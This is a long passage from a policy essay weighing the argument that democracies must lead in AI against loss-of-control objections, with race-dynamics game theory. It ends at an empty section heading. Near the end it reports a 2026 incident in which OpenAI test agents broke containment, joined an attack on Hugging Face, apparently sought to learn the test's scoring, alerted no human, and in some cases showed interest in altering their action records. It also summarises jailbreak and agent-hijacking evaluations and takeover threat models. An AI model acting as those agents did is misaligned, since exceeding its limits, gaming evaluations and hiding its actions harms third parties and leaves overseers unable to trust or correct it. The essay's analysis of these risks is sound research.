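- Global norms: new institutions to set standards for AI. The Decoder's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman warns of authoritarian AI future* adds that Altman wanted them to focus on safety and to include poorer countries.

Altman offered two models for such an institution. One was ICANN, which the American government set up in 1998 to coordinate internet addresses. The other was the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which fits awkwardly with the two-way choice. China is a member, and the agency dates from 1957, when the United States and the Soviet Union were building up their nuclear arsenals. A similar body for AI looks a lot like a third option, because it would let rivals accept common rules before either had won.

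Altman could reply that the choice is about who leads, and that the leader can write rules for others to accept. The nuclear example partly supports him. IAEA inspectors mostly check that countries without nuclear weapons aren't making any, while the five officially recognised nuclear powers keep theirs. An AI agency modelled on the IAEA would protect an American lead, so China would have little incentive to join unless it had already caught up.

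The op-ed also suited OpenAI, which needed the power plants and data centres. In GZERO Media's *What Sam Altman wants from Washington*, Scott Bade of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that Altman wanted the AI industry to become a national champion, as other emerging industries had tried to do.

### What OpenAI asked of Washington in 2025

OpenAI's *AI in America* (2025), an economic blueprint published a week before Donald Trump's second inauguration, defines democratic AI by three principles. The market should be free. Developers and users should be free to direct AI tools as they like, as long as they follow common-sense safety standards. Governments should not use AI to control their citizens or threaten other states. The definition does not require that voters have a say in how companies build AI.

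OpenAI used the idea to ask for investment and lighter regulation. It claimed that $175 billion in global funds was waiting for AI projects, and that the money would flow to projects backed by China if the United States failed to attract it. This again assumes only two options, which is unconvincing because investors could also fund European projects or something other than AI. To argue for lighter regulation, OpenAI cited an 1865 British law that required someone to walk ahead of every car with a red flag, and said that America ended up with the car industry. It wanted companies that volunteered to work with the federal government on testing their models to be exempt from state rules on the same risks. It also wanted to export its models to allies so that they would build on American technology instead of technology funded by the CCP.

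OpenAI developed this framing most fully in its March 2025 submission on the White House's AI Action Plan. Lehane (2025), the company's head of global affairs, presents the plan as a way to ensure that democratic AI prevails over "CCP-built autocratic, authoritarian AI". Two of the advantages he lists for China are American or European laws. The first is state regulation of AI. Lehane counts 781 proposed state bills that year and argues that they would be easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones, so he asks for federal protection from them. OpenAI made the same point to California's governor in its *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, writing that Chinese companies were unlikely to obey American state laws and would benefit when those laws slowed their competitors.

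The second is copyright. Lehane argues that Chinese developers will train on copyrighted works whether or not the law allows it. If American companies cannot rely on fair use, which permits some uses of such works without the owner's consent, he says "the race for AI is effectively over". This is too strong, because a company that loses a fair use case can still buy licences, as OpenAI already does from some news publishers. Licensing everything would be expensive and slow to negotiate, which is a real disadvantage, but Lehane doesn't try to estimate how much it would reduce the American lead. GZERO Media reports that the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had already found it ironic that Altman, in his 2024 op-ed, worried about hackers stealing training data from OpenAI but not about OpenAI taking the data from the people who created it.

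Other requests relate more directly to China. Lehane wanted to keep the Biden administration's three tiers of countries for chip exports but make the top tier much larger. Any country that committed to using AI in ways that promote its citizens' freedoms could join, with no cap on the computing power it could buy. A middle tier would hold countries that had let controlled chips leak to China, and they would face stricter security rules until they improved. China and a few countries aligned with it would get neither the chips nor the AI systems, and the United States would coordinate a global ban on Huawei's chips. Lehane describes the plan in sales terms, calling the world outside China and its allies the "total addressable market".

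In the submission, OpenAI also asks for tax credits, faster permits for power lines, possible exemptions from environmental review, and quicker approval of AI tools for government offices. Six months later, in *Electrons Are Destiny* (2025), OpenAI supported its case for energy by pointing out that China added 429 gigawatts of electricity capacity in 2024, about a third of total US capacity.

Lehane writes that the industry is approaching artificial general intelligence, but he doesn't discuss the danger of losing control of it. The dangers he mentions are espionage, cyberattacks, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. If loss of control is a serious danger, his case for protecting companies from state laws on frontier model safety is weaker, because those laws might reduce the danger. California's SB 1047, one of the bills he names as an example of what companies need protection from,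 was an attempt to do this.

### OpenAI for Countries

In May 2025 OpenAI took the argument to foreign governments with a programme called OpenAI for Countries. Lehane, who announced it, told Axios (*OpenAI launches global push for democratic AI*, 2025) that the world would have to choose between democratic and autocratic AI, and that there was limited time to get much of the world building on the democratic kind. The programme is part of Stargate, the data-centre project that OpenAI had launched at the White House in January with Oracle and SoftBank.

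OpenAI (2025) offers a partner country help with building a data centre on its own soil, a version of ChatGPT adapted to its language and culture, and a fund for local start-ups. In return, OpenAI asks the country to invest in expanding Stargate, and so in continued American leadership. The company hoped to begin with ten countries or regions, and its early partners included the United Arab Emirates, a monarchy. It planned to coordinate every project with the American government, so it asked for Washington's cooperation more than for a new law.

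As in the entente, other countries receive AI and strengthen the American side. But Amodei wanted them to support a strategy for promoting democracy, while OpenAI mainly wants them to become customers and investors. In a paper on the programme's security, OpenAI lists keeping the world's most advanced AI infrastructure in America as one of its guiding principles. A partner therefore gains control over its own data but still depends on an American company for the best models. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI is Wrapping Itself in the American Flag to Sell Democratic AI* describes the programme as an extension of OpenAI's effort to make itself essential infrastructure at home. Such dependence could increase American influence even if it is a bad deal for the partner country.

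### Distillation and chips in 2026

On 12 February 2026 OpenAI sent the US House committee on competition with the CCP a memo on "Updated Stakes for American-Led, Democratic AI", according to a footnote in Mahmood's testimony to the same committee. OpenAI now counted distillation among those stakes. The Taipei Times (2026) reported that it accused DeepSeek of using increasingly well-disguised methods to "free-ride" on the work of American laboratories. According to FDD's *OpenAI Alleges China’s DeepSeek Stole its Intellectual Property* (2026), the memo describes DeepSeek employees reaching OpenAI's models through unauthorised resellers and through third-party routers, which hide where a request comes from.

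Distillation isn't illegal in itself, and companies in many countries use it. By taking the complaint to this committee, OpenAI was asking Congress to treat what might otherwise be a breach of its terms of service as a national security matter. A Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other records, published in The Straits Times as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, supports part of the complaint. Reuters found that Chinese companies and universities use American models to produce training material for their own, and that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do or remove the need for advanced chips.

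OpenAI was slower than Anthropic to support strict chip controls. Kasanmascheff, in *OpenAI Reportedly Backs Tighter AI Chip Controls on China*, reports that the company was growing quieter on the subject in October 2026 but told lawmakers in November that it supported tighter controls. A new OpenAI blueprint on data centres gives the same reason Amodei gave in January, that an advantage in chips leaves room for caution. The blueprint also calls for more American data centres to keep up with China's investment. A country can build data centres quickly and still develop models slowly, but a company that has paid for the chips will be under pressure to use them.

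OpenAI's leaders returned to the idea of an international body in 2026. In May, when reporters asked about Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, Lehane said that AI in some ways transcends ordinary trade disputes and suggested that the United States use its lead to build a system of global governance that China could join, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July Altman proposed an American-led forum in the *Financial Times*. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes him as saying that it could govern the laboratories and guard against commercial pressures that lead to "unsafe racing". Countries and companies that followed its rules would get access to the technology. Altman, who had wanted the democratic world to win in 2024, now also thought that racing could be dangerous.

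OpenAI's general policy agenda of June 2026 doesn't mention China. In it, OpenAI (2026) supports safety laws in California, New York and Illinois, and wants the federal government to test the most capable models and monitor progress towards recursive self-improvement. The company still wants a federal law to replace the state laws eventually. In 2025 it had objected partly because every state might write different rules, and by 2026 it saw some states' rules converging. Even so, the agenda makes the 2025 warnings look less urgent. If enforceable state laws on frontier AI had threatened to let China win the race, OpenAI would have had to explain why these three did not.

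### The essay of November 2026

Altman and Brockman's *People must remain in control of the future* does not mention China, the CCP, democracies or authoritarian states. They look at AI through three "lenses" (national, commercial and human), and only the national one keeps any of the older argument. From that perspective, they write, countries have a growing stake in developing the most capable systems for their security and competitiveness.

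Under the national lens, AI is still a competition, but without the moral contrast that justified it. The 2024 argument was that an American lead was good because of what authoritarian governments would do with one. The sentence about countries' growing stake applies equally to China, and a Chinese developer could quote it to justify catching up. Altman and Brockman may still believe the older argument, since their company had endorsed the chip controls that same month, but they do not use it here. Their reasons for continuing to build AI are scientific discovery, new businesses, medicine and national security.

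They want limits even on a perfectly aligned AI, one whose goals match those of its makers. The limits would rise as safety techniques improve and as people become more capable, and OpenAI and other developers would have to show sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models are doing, because more capable models have become harder to monitor.

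To measure capability they suggest perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts the next piece of a text. If a model gives the actual pieces the probabilities p₁, p₂, … , pₙ, then

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n).

A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. The result depends on which text the testers use and how the model divides it up. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that the measure is hard to compare across laboratories and misses the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code.

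Diario TI also points out that the limits would rest on an agreement among laboratories, with no specific role for governments and no penalty for breaking them, while Amodei wants a law. Neither essay would bind a Chinese laboratory, though Amodei discusses what to do about China. Altman and Brockman write that every frontier laboratory should be willing to give up superintelligence rather than surrender human control, but they don't say what OpenAI would do if a laboratory in Beijing refused. OpenAI's 2024 reasoning implies that it would have to keep building, whereas the new essay implies that it would have to stop at the limit.

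### Google DeepMind and Meta

Google adopted the argument in February 2025, when Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior Google executive, wrote that "democracies should lead in AI development". They appealed to freedom, equality and respect for human rights, and wanted companies and governments that share these values to work together on AI that supports national security. They did not name China. In the same announcement, Google dropped a 2018 promise from its AI principles not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. So Google used the argument mainly to explain a change in what it would sell, and much less to justify building AI. Hassabis has also called for international institutions modelled on the IAEA and on CERN, the European physics laboratory.

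Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, by contrast, argued that American companies should respond to the rivalry with China by sharing their models and relying on being first. He published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward* on 23 July 2024, two days before Altman's op-ed, to accompany a new version of Llama, a model that anyone could download. He thought that keeping American models closed, as some people proposed, would not keep them from China, because Chinese spies are good at their work, a model fits on a thumb drive, and most technology companies cannot protect one. Closed models would therefore be available to a few large companies and America's adversaries, but not to universities and small businesses. When DeepSeek's success raised the prospect that developers everywhere would build on a Chinese open model, Zuckerberg told investors that the world would settle on one open standard and that it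 should be American.

Zuckerberg's argument is strongest if theft is unavoidable, but he gives up on security rather early. Stealing a model takes more effort and carries more risk than downloading one. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese army had adapted an early Llama model for military use. Meta replied that the use was unauthorised, though a licence does little to restrain a foreign army. Days later Meta opened Llama to American defence agencies and contractors. In July 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly.

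### Aschenbrenner's fuller version

Leopold Aschenbrenner gave the most complete statement of the argument in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays of about 165 pages published in June 2024. He had worked on OpenAI's team for controlling superhuman AI until the company dismissed him that year. Extending trends in computing power and training methods, he concludes that AI could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He argues that companies could then run hundreds of millions of copies, which might make a decade's progress in a year or less, resulting in superintelligence.

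He expects this to be militarily decisive. He compares it to the 1991 Gulf War, in which an American-led coalition with a technological lead of a few decades defeated a large Iraqi army within weeks and lost few soldiers. If superintelligence compresses decades of military research into a few years, a lead of a year or two in AI could become a lead of decades in weapons, perhaps enough to disarm a nuclear power. This explains how a modest lead in software could turn into power over other states, which Altman leaves open. But the argument depends on the rapid acceleration he expects, and on factories and armies being able to use new designs nearly as fast as AI can produce them.

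Aschenbrenner also thought about control earlier than most people who made the argument. He says researchers have not yet solved the problem of controlling systems much smarter than people. He expects them to solve it, but warns that a rapid acceleration would leave them very little time. He argued for using part of a lead to work on safety well before Amodei and OpenAI did, and warned that a lead of only two months would force the United States to take risks.

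Aschenbrenner's main complaint is that the laboratories' security was so weak that, in his view, they were practically giving their secrets to the CCP. He also doubts that private companies should be in charge of superintelligence. He predicts that the American government will take over the work by 2027 or 2028, in something like the Manhattan Project, and then offer other countries a share of the benefits in return for accepting limits. If AI is as decisive as the argument requires, government control follows more naturally than the conclusion the companies draw, because a country would be unlikely to let a start-up manage a weapon that could disarm its rivals.

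### Huang's dissent on chips

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, agrees that America should lead but thinks export controls work against that goal. In May 2025 he called them a failure and said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from nearly 95 percent to 50 percent in four years. He thinks China will get chips anyway, and that the controls give Huawei a protected market in which to improve. He also says that about half of the world's AI researchers are Chinese, and that American technology will remain the standard if they use Nvidia's chips, because developers write software for the chips they have.

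Huang has an obvious interest in selling chips, but his argument identifies a real drawback of the controls, though one that comes later than the benefit. Huawei may well become a stronger competitor over ten years, while advocates of controls mostly care about the next few. A lost sale to China also matters less if Nvidia has no chips to spare. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told Transformer for its article *What the GAIN AI Act could mean for chip exports* that every chip Nvidia sold to China would have meant one fewer for a customer elsewhere, usually an American one. Nvidia answered that the H20 chip it sells in China is a separate and less advanced product. Trump had planned to block the H20 but changed his mind after Huang lobbied him in person.

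Huang lost some of this influence in November 2026. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), he resigned after admitting to an affair with a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset. The board reinstated him 11 days later at Trump's urging. The scandal has no bearing on whether his argument is right, but it helped supporters of the three chip bills.

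### How OpenAI's argument differs from Anthropic's

OpenAI and Anthropic both want to keep advanced chips from China and to spread American AI elsewhere, but they started with different goals. Anthropic started with restricting chips, since both Amodei's forecast and his coalition depended on controlling who gets them, while OpenAI started with spreading American AI. Lehane argued that a good strategy should do more than restrict China, and he wanted as much of the world as possible to build on American systems. OpenAI has since moved closer to Anthropic by endorsing the chip bills, and Anthropic now counts global adoption among the areas of competition.

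Wide distribution makes distillation harder to prevent, because every country, reseller or start-up with access to OpenAI's models gives Chinese laboratories another way to collect the models' answers. OpenAI can screen its customers, but it cannot restrict its models' outputs to allies if those models become the world's standard. Anthropic also sells its models widely and has the same problem, but its strategy relies more on controlling chips, which are easier to count than model outputs.

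The companies also differ in what they think a lead is for. Anthropic worries most about military power and repression, so it cares how far ahead the best American model is. OpenAI has written more about markets, investment and whose technology other countries use. In a letter to congressional leaders about computing power, OpenAI argued that the American lead will matter only if the United States can deploy AI to serve its security and values.

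A military advantage might depend on having the very best model, at least for a few months, so the military argument gives a developer some reason to build frontier models quickly. Customers in most countries want a model that is cheap, reliable and good enough, and OpenAI could win many of them without building superintelligence. Its commercial argument is therefore a better reason to build data centres and lower prices than to make models as capable as possible, and it is easier than the military argument to reconcile with the limits that Altman and Brockman now propose.

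## The objection that nobody would control what wins the race

The democratic-lead argument assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will also decide what it does. Tegmark (2024) rejects that assumption in *The Hopium Wars*, his reply to Amodei's entente. He argues that if the United States and China race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), "the only winners will be machines". By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all mental work at least as well as people.

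Tegmark calls this a suicide race rather than an arms race. The winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in a suicide race both sides lose massively as soon as either crosses the finish line, so it makes no difference which one does. Elections, courts and a free press restrain the people who run an American AI company, but they can't restrain a system those people can no longer correct.

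The argument depends on the claim that researchers are closer to building AGI than to controlling it. Tegmark points out that companies mostly train language models not to say harmful things, and he compares this to training a committed Nazi never to reveal his views. The best systems also combine a language model with memory, databases and other software, and he thinks research on controlling such hybrids has barely begun. Racing leaves control further behind, because if the West tries to win, China will too, and both will cut corners on safety.

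He also argues that no company is hiding a good plan for controlling AGI. A company with such a plan should want its rivals to have it, because if it loses the race, it would rather the winner's AGI be under control. This is a strong reason to publish, but a company's silence doesn't prove that it has no plan, since publishing one might reveal how the company builds its models and help a rival win.

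Tegmark would let companies go at full speed with "tool AI", meaning AI that people can control and that helps them with specific goals, such as finding new medicines. They would have to hold AGI back until they could give regulators a figure for how often it fails, as makers of jet engines and nuclear reactors must. He thinks a few decades' wait for AGI would be worth it, since tool AI would bring most of the benefits in the meantime. But his definition of a tool is hard to apply because it includes control. Companies now sell agents that work alone for hours, and a regulator would have to decide whether these are tools before anyone knows how they behave in every situation.

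Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, arguing that if any group builds superintelligence with methods like today's, everyone on Earth will die. They argue that because engineers train these systems rather than design them piece by piece, the systems end up with aims that nobody chose. They also argue that people usually learn to control a technology by watching it fail, but nobody would survive a superintelligence's first serious failure to learn from it.

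If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, it does not matter which country builds the AI. But many people who worry about losing control of AI, including Amodei, think this is possible rather than nearly certain. For them, the objection is a reason for caution that they have to weigh against the fear of China.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the assumptions of people who want the United States to race to superintelligence, and argue that those assumptions imply the race is extremely dangerous. They take no position on how likely loss of control is.

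The argument depends on two assumptions. The first is that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, which would have to include a way around its rivals' nuclear weapons. The second is that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. Without the military advantage, coming second would be tolerable. If governments did not understand the advantage, China would have no reason to race the United States.

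If superintelligence could defeat the armed forces of every great power, it could also defeat those of the country that built it, so losing control of it would be as bad for that country as anything could be.

A decisive advantage also makes loss of control more likely, in their view, because it requires AI to improve very suddenly. If it improved gradually, other countries would keep up, or would see it coming and interfere. Recursive self-improvement could cause such a leap, but researchers would then have very little time to develop new methods of control, and the old ones might not work on much stronger systems. The race makes this worse by moving money and people from research on control to research on capabilities.

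Anyone who expects a sudden leap in AI capabilities will find this objection hard to avoid. Expecting gradual progress makes it avoidable, but also weakens the reason to race. The objection clearly applies to Aschenbrenner, and to Amodei's January 2025 forecast that the United States might keep its lead for good because AI helps make better AI. It applies less to Anthropic's example of Mythos Preview, where a few months' lead in finding software flaws is useful long before anyone has superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman themselves say that the United States can preserve a general technological advantage without racing to superintelligence. The weaker argument for keeping a general lead therefore survives the objection, though it gives companies much less reason to build superintelligence.

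They discuss two dangers besides loss of control. The few people in charge of a superintelligence could overpower their own country's democracy, and the race could lead to war. If China believed that an American project would soon make its nuclear weapons useless, it might attack the data centres while it still could, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons to try to keep the war limited. It might instead steal the technology. American secrecy doesn't solve this, because China keeps up if the secrets leak and has more reason to attack if they don't. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

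China might hold off if it thought it could win the race itself. But this would require a close race, and in a close race neither country has time to spare for safety.

#### Whether each side would rather hold back

Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, a game in which each player prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only out of fear that the other will. People often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither raced. Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with invented payoffs, which for one of the two countries are as follows.

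| | The other country holds back | The other country races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 2 | 1 |

(In their own table, the first number in each box has to belong to the player along the top for the game to match their description.)

Let p be the probability that the other country holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is better when 10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9. On these numbers, a country should hold back even if it thinks the other has only a 12 percent chance of doing so. This is why Katzke and Futerman think an agreement could work without perfect verification.

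The result depends heavily on the value of 2 given to racing alone and winning. They make it low because they think the winner would probably face a war, an uncontrolled system or the end of its own democracy. If it were 9, a country would need to be more than 50 percent sure that the other would hold back before doing so itself. If it were above 10, the game would be a prisoner's dilemma. Someone who thinks that Anthropic could build superintelligence safely, and that an American victory would be good for the world, might well put it above 10. Mowshowitz's question to Amodei, whether he would want an indefinite pause if everyone joined, is in effect a question about this number.

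*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These models assume that governments recognise the danger. A president who thinks that loss of control is science fiction would see different payoffs from those in the table.

Katzke and Futerman also show how a country could rationally choose to build superintelligence despite the danger. Imagine that American leaders see a 10 percent chance of losing control if they build it, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if they don't. If they think Chinese superintelligence would be as bad as losing control, whether or not China could control it, they will build it. The physicist Arthur Compton would have refused to treat the two outcomes as equally bad. When scientists considered whether the first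 atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere, he said it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity.

### What developers can answer

Developers have three replies to the objection, and each of them needs something further to be true.

- *Others will build it anyway, and less carefully.* This requires a rival that would continue at nearly the same speed if American companies slowed down. The rival must also be less careful about control in particular.
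- *A lead buys time for safety.* The lead must be longer than the safety work takes, and the leader must actually stop to do the work.
- *Careful building makes the risk small.* The methods must work on systems stronger than any that researchers have tested, and the builder must be able to notice if they don't.

None of these replies would persuade Yudkowsky and Soares. If no known method can control a superintelligence, a careful builder will fail as surely as a careless one, even with a few extra months.

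### Whether Chinese developers are less careful

In a later post, Tegmark describes a camp within AI safety whose members think superintelligence is inevitable, so their own group should be the one to build it. In Anthropic's version of this argument, the alternative builder is usually a Chinese laboratory.

It is uncertain whether Chinese laboratories are trying to build superintelligence. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of China's main AI conference, finds that they generally think of AGI as AI that is "smart enough to do human work" rather than as a godlike system. An AI that could do all human work would still be enormously powerful, and a laboratory could change its goal if an American company came close to superintelligence. But that change would be a reaction to the American effort, so it doesn't show that China would build superintelligence without that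 effort.

Anthropic reports that 3 of 13 laboratories had published any safety evaluations as of 2025, and that none of the 13 had published results on chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. A laboratory may test its models without publishing the results, so these figures are better evidence of openness than of care.

The compliance rates that Anthropic cites, 94 percent for DeepSeek against 8 percent for American models, come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the American standards agency NIST. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes tests of three DeepSeek models and four American ones. The 94 percent was for R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models. Agents based on R1-0528 were on average 12 times more likely than American ones to obey malicious instructions that would divert them from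 the user's task. In a simulated workplace, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords.

NIST published this comparison in September 2025, and the announcement quotes the Secretary of Commerce saying it shows why relying on foreign AI is dangerous. The government clearly had an interest in the result. But the gap in compliance is so large that some unfairness in the comparison could hardly explain all of it.

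CAISI's results were more mixed for GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model refused most malicious hacking requests, even when testers used the best of 30 public techniques for getting around its safeguards. None of the 31 public hijacking attacks succeeded. The model held out longer than other open models against attacks an automated system designed for it, but not as long as the closed American models.

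It did worse on other tests. When CAISI gave it ten tasks that involved turning a software flaw into a working attack, without saying that the purpose was malicious, it never refused. It answered fewer sensitive questions about biology than the other Chinese models tested, but many more than the American ones. Z.ai had published no results of its own on safeguards. The model's weights are also open, which limits what any safeguard can achieve.

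Z.ai was more cautious with its next model. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed the release of GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* adds that selected security partners took part in the testing. Two weeks is a short delay, and Z.ai can't take the weights back once they are out. Still, a Chinese company held back a model on safety grounds, and American companies present such decisions as a sign of their own responsibility.

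Neither country does especially well at keeping AI safety promises. According to Carnegie Endowment (2025), DeepSeek and sixteen other Chinese companies signed safety commitments in December 2024, promising to look for severe threats and be open about their models' abilities and limits. The text resembles the commitments that companies from several countries had made in Seoul earlier that year. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reported in 2025 that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, but that compliance was uneven around the world. DeepSeek was not among the Chinese companies that renewed the domestic commitments.

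The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* says that the safety frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI "have weak teeth", because they sometimes lack numerical thresholds, truly independent audits or clear rules about who decides. The institute also considers Anthropic's framework comparatively detailed and the company's tests for misaligned behaviour solid. Tegmark is the institute's president, so it is not a neutral judge of companies that are trying to build AGI, but its criticisms are specific enough that a company could disprove them if they were wrong.

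#### Misuse and control are different problems

Most of this evidence is about misuse. A model that obeyed every instruction would fail a refusal test, but its makers could easily control it. The hijacking tests come closer to measuring control because they measure whether an agent keeps to its task, but a human attacker still supplies the bad goal.

Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in Beijing, tries to measure loss of control. Its monitoring project covers 15 leading developers worldwide, including OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, according to *10 Key Insights from the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring*. In May 2026 Concordia AI announced that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety on loss of control stagnated, according to its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*. This trend is worldwide, so it gives no particular support to the idea that American developers are ahead on control.

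Chinese testers may also look for different things. *AI Safety in China #24* reports on a study by CAICT, a Chinese state think tank, which found that foreign tests pay more attention to frontier risks and malicious intentions, while Chinese tests pay more attention to compliance with domestic laws and values. This focus would be a weakness if Chinese laboratories came close to superintelligence. But China's AI regulator did flag loss of control as a risk in September 2026, according to Concordia AI.

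The claim that Chinese developers are less careful is therefore fairly well supported for misuse, though less so for Z.ai's latest models than for DeepSeek's in 2025. It is unproven for loss of control, the danger the objection is about.

### What a close race does to caution

The reply that a lead gives developers time for safety has some support from game theory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of a race to make the first powerful AI to show how sensible competitors can end up taking very large risks. The paper predates all the companies' arguments about China.

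Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. Each team also chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI first. That AI works as its builder intended with probability s, and otherwise causes a disaster.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. With e = 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and with e = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The parameter μ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When μ is small, a team gains a lot by skimping on safety.

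The simplest case is one in which no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. All the teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e, so the team gains εse/μ. But it also makes a disaster more likely if it wins, which costs it ε/n. The teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost:

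se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

If μ is at least as large as en, everyone chooses complete safety. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(en).

Armstrong and colleagues also calculate the risk when each team knows only its own capability, and when every team knows everyone's. With μ = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster.

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
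|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More teams raise the risk because each is less likely to win. A team suffers from its own lack of precautions only if it wins, so a team that expects to lose has little reason to be careful. More enmity also raises the risk, because it gives each team more to gain by beating the others.

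Information about capability can lead teams to take more risks. A team that knows nothing about its own capability chooses an average level of safety. If it learns that it is weak, it knows it can win only by taking risks. If everyone's capability is public, the leader knows exactly how close the next team is and lowers its safety just enough to stay in front.

There are exceptions. When skill matters a lot and each team knows only its own capability, adding teams can lower the risk, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team that took a gamble. When skill and enmity both matter little, it can be safer for teams to know one another's capabilities than to know only their own.

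#### What the model implies about a lead

When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety equals its lead over the next team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.4 gives a 60 percent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.8 gives 20 percent. Anthropic makes a similar argument about neck-and-neck competition. Under this model, export controls may also help. *Red Lines* (2026), a report on the security risks of Chinese AI, counts at least seven Chinese developers with formidable systems. If chip controls took some of them out of the race, the rest would usually face less pressure.

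But what matters in the model is a team's lead over its nearest rival, which for Anthropic or OpenAI is usually another American company. A bigger gap between America and China would make these companies more careful only if they feared a Chinese victory much more than a victory by an American rival. The model can't represent that difference because it sets the same level of enmity between all teams.

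The democratic-lead argument also raises e, because the more strongly companies and politicians believe that a Chinese victory would be a catastrophe, the more risk they will accept to prevent it. In the table, raising e from 0.5 to 1 with two teams and public capabilities nearly doubles the chance of disaster, from 23 to 42 percent. The belief may be true, and if so nobody should give it up just to improve the odds, but exaggerating it is dangerous.

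The model is crude because its teams choose their level of safety once and never talk to each other, while real companies can make agreements, and governments can punish them for breaking the rules. It also overstates what developers can do, because it assumes that any team can achieve complete safety by going slowly enough. Tegmark argues that nobody can achieve complete safety at the moment, however much time they take.

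### The attack on Hugging Face

The attack that alarmed Amodei began in July 2026 as a test of how well OpenAI's agents could carry out cyberattacks. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents separate and inside a closed environment, but hundreds made contact with each other and joined in the break-in. METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI models, investigated and concluded that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

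None of the agents alerted a human, according to ChinaTalk's *China on the Hugging Face Incident*. METR also found that at least a fifth of them showed interest in altering the records of their actions. OpenAI's technical report says that on 20 July, four days after Hugging Face made the attack public, the company identified its agents as the likely attackers.

This bears on the reply that careful building makes the risk small. Some people expect that a company could build and test AGI in a sealed laboratory before releasing it. OpenAI is one of the best-funded AI companies, yet its containment failed during a test of hacking ability, when one would expect the company to be most alert to a breach. It also took days to realise what had happened. Developers who promise to stop if they find that they can't build AI safely need to notice problems sooner.

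The agents' apparent aim, to learn how a test is scored, was also innocuous, yet it led to an attack on another company. Katzke and Futerman warn that even innocuous goals could lead to loss of control, because a capable system may seek power as a means to almost anything.

There are reasons not to make too much of the incident. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack other computer systems, so they may have been more willing to attack these than agents doing ordinary work would be. The damage was small, and people regained control and could reconstruct events in detail. A developer can reasonably say that it is better to discover such failures now, while they do little harm, and that careful building should work this way. That answer holds as long as the failures stay small enough to learn from. Yudkowsky and Soares expect them to stop being small quite suddenly, and the attack on Hugging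 Face is not enough to show whether they are right.

The attack weakens the contrast between careful Americans and careless Chinese. ChinaTalk reports that some Chinese commentators saw it as another case of dangerous American AI getting out of control, and were pleased that Hugging Face had used Z.ai's GLM-5.2 to repair its security.

### Weighing lost control against an authoritarian lead

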